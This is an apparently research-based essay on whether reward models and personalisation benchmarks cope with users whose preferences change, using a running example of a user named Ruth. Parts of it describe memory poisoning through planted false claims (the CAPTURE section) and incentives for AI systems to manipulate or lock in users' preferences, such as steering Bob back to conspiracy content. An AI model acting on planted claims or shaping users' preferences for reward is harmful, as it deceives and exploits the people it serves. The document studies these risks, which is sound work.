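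That reward model comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), whose method shows how loosely a label can be tied to what any one person preferred at any one time. The team collected existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators checked a small part under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more by following the human examples. After eight rounds, an automatic process handled the rest, and 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained. In the automatic stage, pairs the reward model was already confident about stayed in without a new label. If Ruth's March comparison had been in that pool and had matched the model's prediction, it would have been kept without anyone checking whether she still agreed with it.

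### When a user reverses some of her judgements

Suppose Ruth compared 100 pairs of answers about music and has since reversed her judgement on 20 of them. Reward models F and G each match her on 72 of the 80 judgements she still holds. On the 20 she reversed, F matches her old judgement 18 times and G matches her new one 16 times. Each of these pairs has only two answers, so a model that matches one judgement misses the other.

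| | Unchanged (of 80) | Reversed, old labels (of 20) | Score on old labels | Reversed, current labels (of 20) | Score on current labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 72 | 18 | 90% | 2 | 74% |
| G | 72 | 4 | 76% | 16 | 88% |

An evaluator would choose F by 14 points using the old labels, but G by 14 points after asking Ruth again. Even if G matched all 80 unchanged judgements, its score on the old labels would rise only to 84%, compared with F's 90%. A model that predicted Ruth's present views perfectly would score 80% on the old labels.

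This would be easy to miss in a pooled test. If Ruth is one of 50 people who each gave 100 judgements, and F and G do equally well on the other 49, the difference is 14 labels in 5,000, or 0.28 percentage points. The difference would stay large only if many of the others had also changed their minds.

The example assumes that Ruth changed her mind and wasn't just being inconsistent. It also leaves out disagreement between people, which limits any agreement score even when nobody has changed their mind.

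### The ceiling on agreement

Researchers often put agreement between human judges at about 70 to 80%, and treat this as a ceiling on what a reward model can score. The figure varies with the task and how researchers count ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained annotators and a group from the general public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs. They picked opposite winners on only 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group had called a tie. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) cites a lower figure of 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. Participants in Wu's own experiment agreed with that dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

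The ceiling on a reward model's agreement score can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. Suppose that, on every pair, 80% of people prefer the same answer. Two people picked at random will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's answer will match a random person 80% of the time. To score higher, the model would need information about who was judging.

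The same arithmetic applies to one person who answers twice. If Ruth has a fixed preference on every pair but picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, she will agree with herself on 68% of pairs, and a perfect model of her preferences will match 80% of her answers.

### Asking the same person twice

Few datasets allow this check. In the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same answer more than once, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

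*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Participants compared two answers to a question of their own, one written with access to personal details from their past chats and recent life. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but it's unlikely that so many tastes had changed in three days.

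After seeing this result, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. This removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove the first signs that someone's preferences are changing. A person who is starting to favor a different kind of answer will probably prefer it slightly before she prefers it strongly.

By this standard, Ruth's 20 reversals in 100 are unremarkable. A person with fixed preferences who made mistakes about 11% of the time would produce about as many. If that is what happened, neither set of labels is better, and we should average the two scores. F and G then both get 82%, so the evaluator has no reason to prefer either.

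Ratings on a scale also vary. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, with a median gap of 23 days. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.586, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A change in one person's rating had to be about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 to clearly exceed measurement error. People seem more consistent when the question is descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly consistent when they later saw the same pair in reverse order.

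### Why a judgement changes

A reversal may be noise, if Ruth had little preference between the answers and just picked one. It may be a change of mind, if she has learned to follow the theme and now wants answers that help her do so. Or it may be a context effect, if the explanation came after several long-winded answers the second time and looked better by comparison.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort 44 such cases they found in the PRISM dataset. In each case, one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 57% of the cases to people having no real opinion. For example, one annotator scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever struck them at the time, and 9% looked like task errors. Only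 one case looked like a genuine but unsettled view. The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so these percentages don't measure how common inconsistency is.

Their scheme has no category for someone who moves from one settled view to another. They count stability over time as a sign of a genuine preference, and suggest excluding or giving less weight to responses that look like non-opinions. An evaluator who relied on repeat ratings alone could therefore discard Ruth's judgements because she had learned something. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

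Wu's experiment shows that people may hold these judgements loosely. Fifty participants each chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised the answer they had rejected. This is a reason to doubt that every label reflects a settled preference. It doesn't show that the original choices were random, since people may trust the page or not read it closely.

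The direction of the reversals can help tell noise from change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, had two annotators label examples, some of which were repeated without being marked as repeats. The annotators kept 61 and 67 of their 80 repeated labels. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, as we would expect from noise. If all 20 of Ruth's reversals went from answers that dismiss jazz to answers that explain it, chance would be a very poor explanation, since 20 coin tosses all land the same way about twice in a million tries.

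Context could still cause one-way reversals. The second annotator labelled 5.6% of one group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day, though the rate was steady within each batch. To check, the evaluator could ask Ruth a third time under the original conditions. Her new answers should persist if she changed her mind and revert if context caused the reversals.

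Standard training on pooled labels doesn't make this distinction. Suppose the data hold three labels for the dismissive answer and one for the explanation. The Bradley–Terry formula fits them best when it gives the dismissive answer a 75% chance of winning. The result is the same whether Ruth changed her mind before the fourth judgement, made a mistake, or was one of four people with different tastes who each gave one label. The model treats the fourth label as an error around a single preference.

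The agreement score may not reveal that some labels no longer match people's preferences. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels at random. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell steadily as more labels were swapped. It had halved when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. Real changes of mind wouldn't be random, so these results may not apply to them, but a tester shouldn't take steady accuracy as evidence that the labels still match people's preferences.

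### Whether comparisons go out of date

Comparisons seem to stay valid longer than verdicts on whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast on LMArena (then Chatbot Arena) between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models that hadn't changed, and voters didn't know which models they were judging. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose over time within individual voters' votes, and differences in the prompts didn't explain the increase.

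Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy without changing which model they preferred overall. This counts against the view that preference labels in general soon go out of date, because a pairwise label can stay correct when standards rise equally for both answers.

The result is weaker evidence about Ruth. Visitors compared the same two models, but usually on new questions, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would repeat a judgement on the same two answers. The average could also stay flat while people changed in opposite directions, as when one voter comes to like long explanations and another tires of them. Some changed votes may also be missing from the data, because Jia and colleagues removed the "both are bad" votes before their analysis.

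### Personalised benchmarks

In some newer tests, the right answer depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that come with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these wishes and another that avoided them. Human raters found both good in general, but gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the second about 1.5. The best reward model chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its best subject area.

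This allows Ruth to differ from other users but not from her earlier self, because the dataset has only one question per user. It also includes a profile of up to ten items from the user's history, selected for their relevance to the question. But the reward model isn't given this profile in the main test, since most reward models aren't built to use one, so a good score can't come from knowledge of the user. Ma and colleagues think models beat chance because personal wishes overlap with what people want in general.

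*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the preference into the prompt instead. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles, and each answer has a prompt that makes it the best choice. For a question about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a workshop with teenagers. The best reward model was right on 70% of pairs, but picked the best of all four answers only about 49% of the time. If Ruth asked for a beginner's guide in March and a technical analysis in September, a model that did well on this test should follow both requests. However, she would have to state her preference each time, and the test includes no earlier record that might lead the model to favor a different answer.

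The leaderboard by Jia and colleagues comes closest to letting a user change. She can state what she wants from an answer, and a reward model ranks the language models by her criteria. Opposite preferences about length nearly reversed the ranking, with a Kendall correlation of −0.83. Ruth could therefore come back in September, enter new criteria and get a new ranking. The reward model chose the answer that fitted the criteria in 97.27% of cases, but a language model had inferred those criteria from the pairs of answers. The figure shows that the reward model can apply stated criteria, but not that the criteria matched what the voters had in mind.

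None of the three shows whether a model that has learned Ruth's old judgements would stop applying them when she changes. Testing that would require dated judgements from the same people.

### How well agreement predicts the result

Developers use reward models to select the best of several answers or to train a language model, and the agreement score predicts results better for the first use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each select from 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the average results on other tests. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model. Low scores predicted poor results, but some high-scoring reward models also did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Among well-matched reward models, scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to much the same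 performance.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They explain that a wrong ranking matters only if it affects what the language model learns. For example, a reward model might rank a bad answer above a good one but still score the bad one below the average of the language model's current answers. Training then usually won't make the bad answer more likely, so the mistake does little damage. A version of accuracy that ignored such errors usually predicted improvement better, though still weakly.

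Earlier work supports this. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't always lead to better training results, perhaps because most scores were already above 90. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that during training, a reward model scores the language model's own answers, which may differ a good deal from those in the benchmark.

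Ma and colleagues found that their personalised test predicted results better than earlier personalised tests did, for both selection and training. They judged those results against the same kind of user wishes that defined the test, so some of the match between the test and the results is to be expected.

These studies measure quality with correct answers, stated wishes, a second reward model or a language model as judge. Even a perfect correlation with such measures wouldn't show that users would still approve of the answers after changing their minds. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that developers often train and evaluate with the same signal, human approval, so training and evaluation tend to fail together. If developers used F to select answers for Ruth and then graded those answers by her old judgements, F would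 look excellent.

### Collecting fresh labels

The obvious defence is to keep collecting labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes workflows in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model. If the developers asked Ruth again in September, they would see that G now matches her better than F does. They could also repeat some comparisons in every round to measure shifts in the judges' standards. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own results, which cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

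Such repeats can change a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to their researchers' first ratings and had it select new ideas for a second round. The system seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. That idea's rating rose by 0.44 points on average, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the correction is uncertain.

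New training doesn't always involve new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a language model trained on prompts from HH-RLHF in a stage where one of the Skywork models released in 2025 gave every reward. Even in their eight rounds, Liu and colleagues worked on existing comparisons, and the people who checked them weren't necessarily the people who had made them. If new annotators give different labels, the reason may be only that they are different people.

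Fresh labels from Ruth herself would solve that problem but leave two others. First, if her assistant has spent six months agreeing that jazz is shapeless, she may still prefer that answer in September partly because of the assistant. Experiments could test whether flattering assistants have this effect, but the new label would look the same either way. Second, she may give her judgement too soon. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that feedback given straight after an answer may overrate its surface qualities and miss consequences that appear later. Ruth might enjoy being agreed with on the day, then hear the record again a month later and wish she had read the explanation. Collecting more same-day judgements wouldn't reveal this.

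## Testing whether a model notices that a user has changed

Real conversations rarely show whether a model drops an old preference once the user has changed, because people seldom say when a preference changed or why. Several recent benchmarks use simulated users instead. The designers decide when each user changes and what she prefers afterwards, so they can mark a model wrong for answering with the recorded preference instead of the current one.

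### How HorizonBench works

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out a user's current preferences from a long chat history. The November 2026 version has 4,245 questions and 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 4,300 turns.

The method starts with a list of the user's preferences, such as a liking for advice told as a story. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the list. When one does, a language model invents the event and changes two to five related preferences to clearly different values. It then writes conversations that match the user's preferences at each date. In one of them, the user mentions the event but not her new preferences. Later conversations may reflect the new preferences, but in some histories the event is the only evidence that they changed.

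The test presents a new conversation and five possible replies at least 30 days after the user last expressed the preference. One reply fits the user's current preference, one fits the outdated preference, and the other three fit preferences the user has never had. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes replies that tell comforting stories. After a fire at her restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. She then asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate. The outdated reply describes her walking to City Hall like the hero of a film, and the correct one gives her three things to rehearse.

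Ruth's case would work the same way. In March she enjoys jokes about jazz being shapeless, in June she mentions that she has started jazz piano lessons, and in September she asks about a record. An agreement score based on her March judgements would reward a reply that repeats the joke, but this test would count it as an error.

Li and colleagues also had five models try each question without the full history, and kept only the questions that all five got wrong, 9.4% of 45,006 candidates. The filter removes questions that a model could answer from the options alone, but it lowers scores. Ten of the 25 models in the main test scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When the filter required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often an assistant would get a preference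 wrong in ordinary use.

### What the models got wrong

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. The test covered eight models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini), nine from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 3 Pro and Flash; and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite) and eight from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5).

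All 25 models chose the outdated preference in more than 25% of their errors, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The average was 29.2%, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 models. All 25 also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

These effects are consistent but small. Accuracy averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so the models mostly failed for reasons unrelated to change. The outdated reply's share of errors also depended on which language model wrote the questions. It was 38.2% on questions written by o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on the two larger sets written by other models, about what it would be if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

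A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models fail to infer the change. Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them different amounts of the history.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

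Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the difficulty wasn't in finding the evidence. Adding a sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Adding a control sentence about clearing out an email inbox instead made no real difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 4.6 points, so the stated preference may account for only about half of that model's gain. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% with the full history, so newer models can exceed 52.8%, although the sample is small.

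Searching the history for relevant messages, a common way to give an assistant a memory, lowered performance. With a keyword search, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. That conversation can share few words with the question, as when a message about piano lessons is relevant to a question about a record.

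The answer the benchmark counts as correct isn't always the one people would infer. Three annotators read the conversation about the life event and were told the old preference. In 86.7% of 60 cases, at least two of them chose the new preference, which is the benchmark's answer. On the 42 questions where all three chose it, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 76.2% when given the full history, so disputable answers explain only part of the errors.

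The format also makes a model choose among five replies, none of which asks Ruth what she wants, as a careful assistant might. Piano lessons make it more likely that she wants explanations, but she may still enjoy the jokes. How much this limitation matters depends on how often an event like hers changes what a person wants.

### How often real people changed

Li and colleagues based the 15% chance on a study of 160 people, who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey they described a new experience planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same six again.

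Among the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% had two to five of the six ratings move by at least three points (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This share depends heavily on the threshold. It is 69.6% for moves of at least one point, 45.7% for two and 6.6% for four. A three-point move could take Ruth from mildly disliking jazz to liking it, whereas a one-point move might not change which record she would choose.

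The share of preferences that changed is much lower than the share of events that met the three-point threshold. In those events, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved that far. This comes to about 8% of all the ratings in the sample, leaving out events where only one rating or all six moved. Over two weeks, the fixed-preference assumption probably held for most preferences, even among those that people thought might change. The assumption becomes riskier as the data age and people go through more events. If each event independently had a 17.5% chance of causing such a shift, someone who went through six events would have a 68% chance of at least one shift.

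Some of the movement may be noise. The 17.5% isn't compared with how far ratings move in two weeks without an event, though the surveys included 52 other preferences that could help provide a baseline. In the study described earlier, in which researchers rated the same idea twice, the change that clearly exceeded measurement error covered about the same share of the range as three points on a seven-point scale.

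Participants had also planned these events. People tend to plan things that suit their tastes, and looking forward to an event may change their preferences before the first rating. Illness, redundancy and other shocks might change people more, but the benchmark applies the same 15% chance to such events, including the restaurant fire. The participants weren't typical either, since 159 of the 160 were aged 18 to 39 and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training. The 15% figure is a useful first estimate of how often preferences shift around planned events, but it doesn't measure how often an assistant changes its users.

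Other benchmarks make change far more common. In one dataset from *EvoArena* (2026), about 85% of the eligible preferences change one to five times. A model that treats every hint as a change of mind could score well on this dataset and still annoy most of the people in the study above.

### When to update, ask or leave a preference alone

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) lets a model get credit for asking about a user's preferences. It distinguishes preferences that are established, uncertain or revised. For example, a preference is established when a user says she likes savoury food, uncertain when she later mentions exploring local bakeries, and revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Annotators read 500 such dialogues in five languages and chose the reply they preferred.

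| Reply | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for more information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even after a revision, annotators chose an immediate adjustment only about a quarter of the time. Many people would think it a good reply if Ruth's assistant asked whether she still wanted the jokes, but HorizonBench has no way to reward that reply.

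Dey and colleagues then tested eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four smaller open models. When the user's preference was uncertain, the models picked an acceptable reply 82.4% of the time from four options, two of which were acceptable. The replies they wrote themselves were acceptable only 36.9% of the time, because they usually kept using the old preference. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how well an assistant handles change in conversation. Giving the models an accurate history of the user's preferences made almost no difference, but training aimed at this problem helped. In four open models, 65.5% of replies were acceptable after this training, compared with 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

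Sometimes the right reply sets aside a preference that hasn't changed. Ruth may love loud rock and still not want it on a playlist for a baby's nap. *PairPref* (2026) pairs two situations with the same preference and the same request. The model succeeds only if it follows the preference in the situation where it applies and sets it aside in the other. This catches models that always follow a recorded preference as well as those that abandon it too easily.

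*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 56 users with over 2,000 preferences and has models order deliveries, book travel and arrange visits to shops and restaurants for them. Between tasks, some preferences appear, disappear or change, and the model has to infer these changes from conversations and records of behaviour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.503 across four attempts at each task and succeeded on all four in about a third of tasks. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic scored only 52.7% and 51.2% even when given the users' true preferences. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to detect a change, since it may have identified the right preference and still ordered the wrong thing.

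Better memory can help with this. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief about a user with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. If Ruth says she now prefers jazz, the system marks her old preference as superseded. If she asks the assistant to stop bringing up rock, it marks that preference as retracted, though she may still like rock. On VitaBench 2.0, this method gave the best results of the memory systems compared, and it performed more consistently than giving the model the full history.

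### Telling a real change from a planted one

A test that only rewards updating will favour an assistant that believes everything it reads. A document or web page could contain a false statement about what Ruth wants, and an assistant that saved it would seem to have noticed a change in her preferences. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,400 simulated episodes designed to separate real changes from apparent ones. Some users don't change, some change abruptly or gradually, some are only being sarcastic, and in some episodes another party plants a false claim. Other episodes test conflicts between what the user wants and safety.

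On the 480 episodes kept for testing, a memory that favours recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes, the highest rate of any realistic system. An evaluator who looked only at genuine changes would have chosen this memory, even though planted claims succeeded against it most often, 51.6% of the time. A memory that accepted only statements from the user's own messages cut that rate to 20.0%, but followed only 74.1% of genuine changes. The CAPTURE system, which uses the conversation history and can ask the user when it is unsure, followed 83.5% of genuine changes, and 11.5% of planted claims succeeded against it.

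Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit on rules that consider only where a statement came from and how long ago something last confirmed the old belief. Against the most skilful attacker their assumptions allow,

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how different planted and genuine statements look on those two features, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts 30% of planted claims must reject at least 50% of genuine changes. Asking the user can get round the limit because it brings in new information.

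The security advantage shrank when an attacker adapted to the system. Planted claims then succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the source-based rule, a difference that could be due to chance. CAPTURE transferred to HorizonBench without further training. It scored 0.72 on resolving contradictions, against 0.58 for the memory that favours recent statements, but the two were about equal on revising beliefs. These measures differ from the accuracy scores above, so they can't be compared with the 52.8%.

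### Following a change and causing one

These tests all allow for change or false signs of it, so they drop the no-change claim. But they mostly keep the no-influence claim, because the simulated user's preferences follow a script whatever the assistant does. They also keep a new form of the right-standard claim, that the assistant should serve what the user prefers now.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) go further in *ProgressGym* by using changes in moral views over nine centuries. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained a language model on texts from that time to stand in for its people. They then asked each model questions about values and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, to measure how similar two sets of views were.

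PG-Follow tests tracking on a historical scale by comparing an AI system's values in each century with the values of that century. PG-Predict also rewards similarity to later centuries. For each century, it takes the system's closest match with that century or any later one, then adds up the results. If a system's similarity to three successive centuries is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, it scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9. If the 0.9 came last, it would be the best match at every step, and the score would be 2.7. In both tests, the system's behavior has no effect on the course of history.

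PG-Coevolve drops the assumption that the AI system doesn't influence people. At each step, the model standing in for people learns from the AI system's outputs as well as from the next century's texts. The score measures how close that model's values are to those of later centuries. A system that held people to their old views would score badly, so this test, unlike the others, can penalise entrenchment.

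The test doesn't consider how the system changes people. The human stand-in learns directly from the system's outputs and has no chance to weigh reasons or object, so good arguments and relentless pressure could earn the same score. The test also measures progress by the direction of history. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and say that their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. With one training method, aligning the system to each century in turn scored 36.7, extending the latest trend scored 36.5, and a more elaborate forecast scored 39.0.

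### Helping a user change

The closest thing to a test of support for an individual user is GoalPref-Bench, from *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026). It has 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with what they would rather do now. One contrasts extreme workouts with a gradual programme that would avoid injury. Ruth would face a similar conflict if she wanted to learn to like jazz but asked for rock tonight. A language model judges whether the assistant's replies serve the long-term goal.

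Kelley and Riedl had Qwen3 235B play both the assistant and a user who spent ten rounds arguing for the immediate preference. The assistant increasingly gave in, especially when the user's arguments drew on supposed personal experience. A tracking test might score this as responsiveness, since the assistant moved towards what the user was asking for.

GoalPref-Bench checks what the assistant recommends, but doesn't measure whether anyone gets closer to the goal. It also replaces a fixed preference with a goal fixed in advance. If Ruth decided after some thought that she didn't want to learn to like jazz after all, an assistant that accepted her decision would lose marks, just as it would for giving in to a passing mood.

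*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow users' instructions when they reorder recommendations. Its 200 simulated users, based on more than a million real social-media interactions over 30 days, can tell an assistant in the feed to show more of something, drop a topic or go beyond their usual interests. Ruth's wish to explore jazz could therefore count before she had played any, which it couldn't in the held-out tests described earlier. But the benchmark doesn't check whether the model's choices would help her come to like jazz.

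The benchmark's method of inferring preferences from behaviour is less helpful to her. It requires strong support for a long-term preference, such as 20 separate explicit actions, and treats isolated contradictions as noise. These rules filter out accidental actions, but they could also exclude a taste that is just beginning, or record it only as a short-term interest.

None of these benchmarks tests whether an assistant questions a change caused by manipulation. CAPTURE comes nearest, but its benchmark tests whether a system can tell who wrote a statement. Suppose Ruth's assistant has spent six months telling her that jazz is shapeless, and she now writes that she has lost interest in it. The benchmark would reward a system for accepting this change because Ruth wrote the statement herself and her taste really has changed. To score this case differently, a test would need a record of what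 the assistant had told her, evidence of what she would have wanted without that influence, and a standard for deciding which influences she would endorse.

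## What happens when a system is trained on a frozen record of preferences

Developers also use these scores to pick the best candidate system or to train a model to score higher. Training tries out far more behaviour than a choice between two finished candidates does, and if changing the user raises the score, the system may learn to do that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when a score would reward this.

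### A decision process in which the user can change

The usual mathematical model for training a system over many steps is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A reward function R gives each step a number. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. R never changes, so the model doesn't account for a user whose preferences change.

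Carroll and colleagues add the user to the things that can change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" θ of the user, meaning anything that affects how she judges the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given the present ones and the action
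- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ

For Ruth, θ could be "rock fan" or "jazz fan", and playing her a jazz record could change the chance that she moves from one to the other. The same record then has two rewards, one for Ruth as a rock fan and one for Ruth as a jazz fan. The definition doesn't specify which reward to use, so the developer has to choose an objective, a formula that scores a whole history of interactions. If a single policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have, it is the natural choice, although another policy would still score higher under some objectives. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Treating θ as one more feature of the world doesn't avoid the choice, since someone must still decide whose judgement applies at each step.

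They define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, π_noop. A policy π influences the user if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

A policy influences a user if her likely course of change differs from the one she would have followed without the system. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user.

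Drift is whatever change happens under π_noop, so a system that follows Ruth's drift without altering it has no influence on her. Entrenchment counts as influence even though Ruth stays the same, because she would have changed without the system. Side effects also count, so a service that played tracks at random would influence Ruth if those tracks changed her taste. The baseline is the weak point, because doing nothing could mean silence, an alphabetical list or a bare search box on a streaming service, and Ruth might develop differently with each. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice.

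### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the main example, Bob is either "natural" or "influenced". At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which leaves him influenced, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob judges these actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
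| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob also judges what he should see when he is in the other state. Natural Bob wouldn't want the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob would want it even if he stopped being one. The totals over five steps depend on which Bob's judgement the developer uses.

| Who scores every step | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
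| Bob as he was at the start, if natural | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he was at the start, if influenced | −500 | 500 |
| Bob as he is at each step, starting natural | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end, starting natural | 50 | 500 |

The top two rows use the initial-reward objective, which adds up R_θ₀, the frozen record, over all steps. The best policy leaves Bob alone if developers record his preferences while he is natural, but keeps him influenced if they record them while he is influenced. In the second case, if a friend later changes Bob's mind and he no longer wants the content, the frozen function still gives 100 for showing it and −100 for holding back. The system therefore shows it, and Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

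A system can also prevent a change before it starts. In a thought experiment based on a cooking video game, a player likes delivering finished dishes and doesn't care about carrying onions, but doing either task makes her like it more. A robot partner trained on her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from ever delivering an onion to the pot, even when the delivery would raise the team's score. Similarly, a service trained over a long horizon on Ruth's preference for rock might avoid recommending a good jazz record. If she liked it, she might start choosing jazz herself, and the old reward function gives those plays a low score. This goes further than the held-out tests described earlier, which only treated jazz as a wasted slot.

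### Whether fresh labels undo the lock-in

Suppose the developers ask Bob for new labels after he has been influenced. He gives 100 to more conspiracy content, and the retrained system does what the old one did. This is why Carroll and colleagues think periodic retraining may not be enough. Asking Ruth for new judgements after her assistant has spent six months telling her that jazz is shapeless has the same problem.

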